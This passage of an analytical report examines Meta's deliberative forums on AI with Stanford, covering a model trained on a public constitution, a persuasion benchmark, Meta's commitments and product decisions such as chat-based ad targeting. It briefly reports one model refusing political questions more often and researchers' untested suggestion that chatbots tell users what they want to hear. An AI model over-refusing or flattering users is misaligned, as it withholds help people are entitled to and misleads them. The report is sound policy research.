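About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

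On political questions, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans' opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing to answer more often, which fits the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow people's rules for AI without giving answers that match their opinions.

The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on public principles, but it does not settle what "informed" means, and "respectful" is just as vague. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles and had no direct measure of how closely it followed its constitution. Participants voted on one another's statements but did not deliberate through briefings, small-group discussions and expert panels, as Meta's participants did. Meta's forum, however, did not produce a trained model.

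### Using the forum as a benchmark

DeliberationBench, which Hewitt and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the forum's data to evaluate how conversations with a model change people's opinions, rather than to decide how the model should behave. Persuasion can inform people or manipulate them, and there is little agreement on which opinions a model should encourage, so Hewitt and colleagues use deliberation as their standard. If talking to a model shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, they count that as initial evidence that the model's influence is benign.

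The standard comes from the American results of four Stanford polls held between 2019 and 2023. One was Meta's forum, and the others covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and electoral reform. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. As a control, a quarter of the participants had a conversation about travel instead. Everyone rated the proposals before and after their conversation.

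People's ratings of the forum's proposals moved by an average of 1.3 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and 44% of those who discussed them said the chatbot had changed their views. The models did fairly well by the benchmark's standard, since the average shifts tended to follow the forum's (p = 0.01), and all six had very similar effects. Unlike the original polls, the conversations did not reduce disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because models tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

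The benchmark paper acknowledges that somebody has to select the facts in a deliberative poll's briefings, and that the ideal behind such polls comes from Western liberal democracy. It also acknowledges that a model could shift opinion in the same direction as a poll by quite different means, or lose points for telling people something true that the poll's participants never heard. For these reasons, it advises developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

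The forum is a noisy benchmark for models because few of the shifts in American participants' opinions were clearly distinguishable from the control group's. Its questions are also about chatbots, and a chatbot company sponsored it. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model's departures from the benchmark deserve particular suspicion when they benefit its maker. But agreement can also benefit the maker, because a chatbot that makes its users more comfortable with chatbots will score well wherever the forum had the same effect on participants.

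## What Meta promised and what it has reported since

Before the forum, Meta firmly promised only to publish the results. Clegg wrote in June 2023 that the company "will publicly release the findings", but said only that the principles participants favoured "could" help inform its systems. Early in 2024, Democracy Technologies reported that Meta was still reviewing the results before deciding what to do.

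When Meta announced the results in April 2024, Broxmeyer firmly committed the company to holding a similar forum in several other countries. The language about using the results was much weaker: Meta's teams "have been reviewing these findings as they can help plan for future work". Meta was also "considering" other ways to bring public input into product development, and planned to share what came of them in its Transparency Center, the part of its website that covers its policies and their enforcement.

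In April 2025 Meta and Stanford made more specific commitments. They were responding to "important feedback from stakeholders", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The table lists the main commitments and their status in mid-2026.

| When | Commitment | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Meta will publish the forum's results | Done in April 2024 |
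| April 2024 | Meta will hold a similar forum in several other countries | Done in October 2024 |
| April 2024, and again after the 2024 forum | Stanford's later reports will examine participants' reasoning | The lab's list of AI projects includes no such report |
| April 2025 | Meta will say more about how it acts on the results, with updates "throughout the year" | A short account of the 2023 forum's effects, with no later additions |
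| April 2025 | Stanford will hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 | Neither Meta's forum pages nor the lab's list mentions them |
| April 2025 | Meta will support a consortium of independent researchers, leading to a conference that year | Researchers have published papers, but none clearly from the consortium, and the lab's list does not identify a conference |

### The later forums

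In the 2024 forum, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. Chang and colleagues report that another 1,033 people formed the control group and that each country again had its own independent sample. The samples of participants averaged about 177 people, less than half the 2023 size, so the estimates for each country are less precise. But participants had only 19 proposals to discuss, by CDDRL's count, half as many as in 2023. They supported humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents tailored to their own culture or region over standardised ones.

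Meta then took part in two forums that went beyond these commitments. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in what the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the first industry-wide forum. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were less wary if the agent needed the user's approval before finalising an action.

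Stanford also named some of the organisations that vetted the briefing materials for this forum, which it had not done for the 2023 one. They included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group.

In the same month, another 550 people in the same two countries discussed wearable AI devices, such as smart glasses, in a forum that Meta ran with Stanford. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that Americans wanted individuals to decide how to use the devices, while Indians slightly preferred government rules in public places.

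### Disclosure and outside research

Meta has been less forthcoming about what it does with the results. Its account of the 2023 forum's effects takes up a few paragraphs in the Transparency Center. Meta last updated that page in March 2026, but the text is identical to a version it published before the November 2025 forums. Meta may have written the account to honour the April 2025 promise. If so, it added nothing about the 2023 forum afterwards.

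Meta discloses even less about the later forums. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarise participants' views without naming any decision that followed. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says that the wearables product teams "receive briefings" on the work. The 2025 forums may be too recent to have changed any products, but the 2024 forum was 17 months old when Meta last updated its page.

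The calls with past participants may well have happened, since private video calls don't necessarily leave a public record. The participants are best placed to confirm whether they did.

Researchers outside Meta have used the forum's data, but nothing links their work to Meta's promise. Goyal and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford, thank the Stanford lab for making the survey data available. Hewitt and colleagues paid for their benchmark with grants from the Future of Life Foundation, the Institute for Humane Studies, the Cosmos Institute and FIRE, an American free-speech group. Neither paper's acknowledgements mention the consortium or funding from Meta.

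The conference is also hard to trace. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its projects in this area, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, includes an invitation-only symposium on AI agents in summer 2025. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced another for July 2026, with a call for one- to three-page papers on subjects such as trust in AI. The 2025 symposium was in the right year, and consortium members may have presented work there, but the lab does not describe either event as the promised conference.

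Stanford's missing reports on reasoning matter because Meta cannot learn from the ratings alone why people objected to something. For 2023 the nearest substitute is BIT's reading of a sample of the discussions. Goyal and colleagues' analysis of a 2021 deliberation gives an idea of what a fuller study could find. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the deliberation, which was organised with American colleges and had 617 participants. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views. Whether an argument was new to the group made no detectable difference. These are correlations, but they also held for people who had only listened.

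### The effects Meta claims

Meta's claims about the 2023 forum have become stronger over time. In April 2024 its teams were still reviewing the findings. By September, Meta (2024) was calling the input "important in shaping the ongoing development of our AI products and services". The current page credits the results with helping to shape "some of the most foundational choices to date" in its generative AI products. Meta gives four examples:

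- Participants' wish for control and transparency guided features that disclose AI activity, such as user notifications.
- The findings informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory.
- They helped a team of design and product experts choose "a more neutral user experience" as the initial default for AI agents.
- Participants stressed the importance of considering vulnerable users, and this informed Meta's product strategy.

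An outsider can check whether Meta's chatbot has notifications and a memory, but not whether the forum influenced either. The claim about a neutral default is the most informative of the four, because it describes a specific decision by a particular team. It also fits the survey, in which clear majorities wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. But Meta does not say which product the team was working on, when the team decided or what it would otherwise have chosen. It is also unclear whether "neutral" means inoffensive or less humanlike. The claim about vulnerable users does not identify any change.

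Meta gives a better example from its metaverse forum, which it says "played a direct role" in its decision to add mute assist to the tools it offers creators on its Horizon platform. Mute assist is a form of automatic speech detection for public virtual worlds. Because Meta names the feature and describes what it does, anyone can confirm that it exists and compare it with what participants said about harassment, but outsiders have only Meta's word for the "direct role". In June 2026, three and a half years after the metaverse forum, mute assist was still the only feature that Meta credited to any forum in its overview of the programme.

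Meta has a reasonable explanation for being less specific about 2023. It says it designed that forum to give lasting direction on values, which it can apply to many product decisions. A principle such as telling users what a chatbot remembers could influence dozens of small choices without leading to a separate feature. But Meta could publish evidence of this, such as a design document that cites the results or a plan that changed because of them. It could also say which findings it decided not to follow, since if its teams weighed 38 proposals seriously, they probably rejected some.

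Without such evidence, it is hard to tell whether a forum's results influenced a company or only matched its existing plans. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said of the industry-wide forum that its results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". If so, the results supported what Cohere was already doing.

### Memory

Comparing Meta's later products with the forum's results is another way to look for influence, but it cannot establish whether there was any. A company may build what participants wanted for purely commercial reasons, or consider their wishes carefully and still decide against them.

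Meta AI, the company's chatbot, has a memory feature that matches the 2023 results well. Participants in every country had most favoured memory that users can see and delete. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) says the company began in late 2024 to let the chatbot remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. Users in the United States and Canada could tell it what to remember, and it could also pick up details from context, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta AI can now remember details from your chats*. They could also delete its memories.

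Meta had a strong reason to add memory anyway, because Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT already had it. The forum may have influenced the controls more than the decision to add the feature, but the option to delete is an obvious safeguard that a design team might well have included without public input.

The feature fits the 2024 results less well. CDDRL reports that participants preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers over having memory on by default or being asked only once. A chatbot that picks up details from context is closer to the default they liked less. In its summary of that forum, Meta omits this preference and says only that participants supported memory "as long as transparency and user controls are in place". The comparison is loose, however, because Meta launched the feature before Stanford published those results, and nobody from North America took part in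 the forum.

### Chats and advertising

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the content and advertising they see on its platforms. Meta (2025) said it would begin notifying users on 7 October and make the change on 16 December. By then more than a billion people were using Meta AI every month.

Fortune (2025) reported that anyone who did not want their chats to influence their ads would have to stop using Meta AI. Meta pointed to its ad preferences and feed controls, but these adjust what people see and do not keep their chats out of the system. According to Particle.news' *Meta to Use Meta AI Chat Conversations to Personalize Feeds and Ads*, Meta said it would not target ads using sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics. The first rollout excluded the European Union, and therefore Germany and Spain.

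The forum did not cover advertising, so Meta's decision does not contradict any particular result.

It does conflict with Meta's own summary of what participants wanted, which was user controls and "clear transparency about what data was being used". Someone who asks Meta AI to help plan a camping trip might be happy for it to remember the trip, and can delete that memory later. But they cannot keep the conversation out of Meta's advertising system.

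Meta could also have been clearer with users. Belanger (2025), in *Meta won't allow users to opt out of targeted ads*, reported that the first notification said only that Meta would use "your info in new ways to personalize your experience". Users had to click through to learn that this included their AI chats. Support in the forum for chatbot memory depended heavily on users being told about it, and many people will not read past the first message.

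None of this proves that Meta ignored the forum. Most of its revenue comes from advertising, and someone at the company may have raised participants' views and lost the argument. Meta has not said how it weighed those views, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone raised them.

### Romantic chats with minors

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta policy document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

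The forum offers only indirect evidence of what the public would have thought of these rules, because all participants were adults and the survey did not cover children. Still, large majorities wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance, and they would hardly have been more permissive about children. The rules are hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy. The people who wrote the rules may never have seen the forum's results, or the concern may have influenced other decisions, but Meta's account is too brief to show which.

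Three weeks after the Reuters story, Siu called the reporting on Meta's guidelines a "stark reminder" of how companies set the rules for AI, and said that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She warned that without more public involvement, people would discover the consequences of companies' decisions "only when investigative reporting forces transparency". She also promoted the coming industry-wide forum, which was voluntary too.
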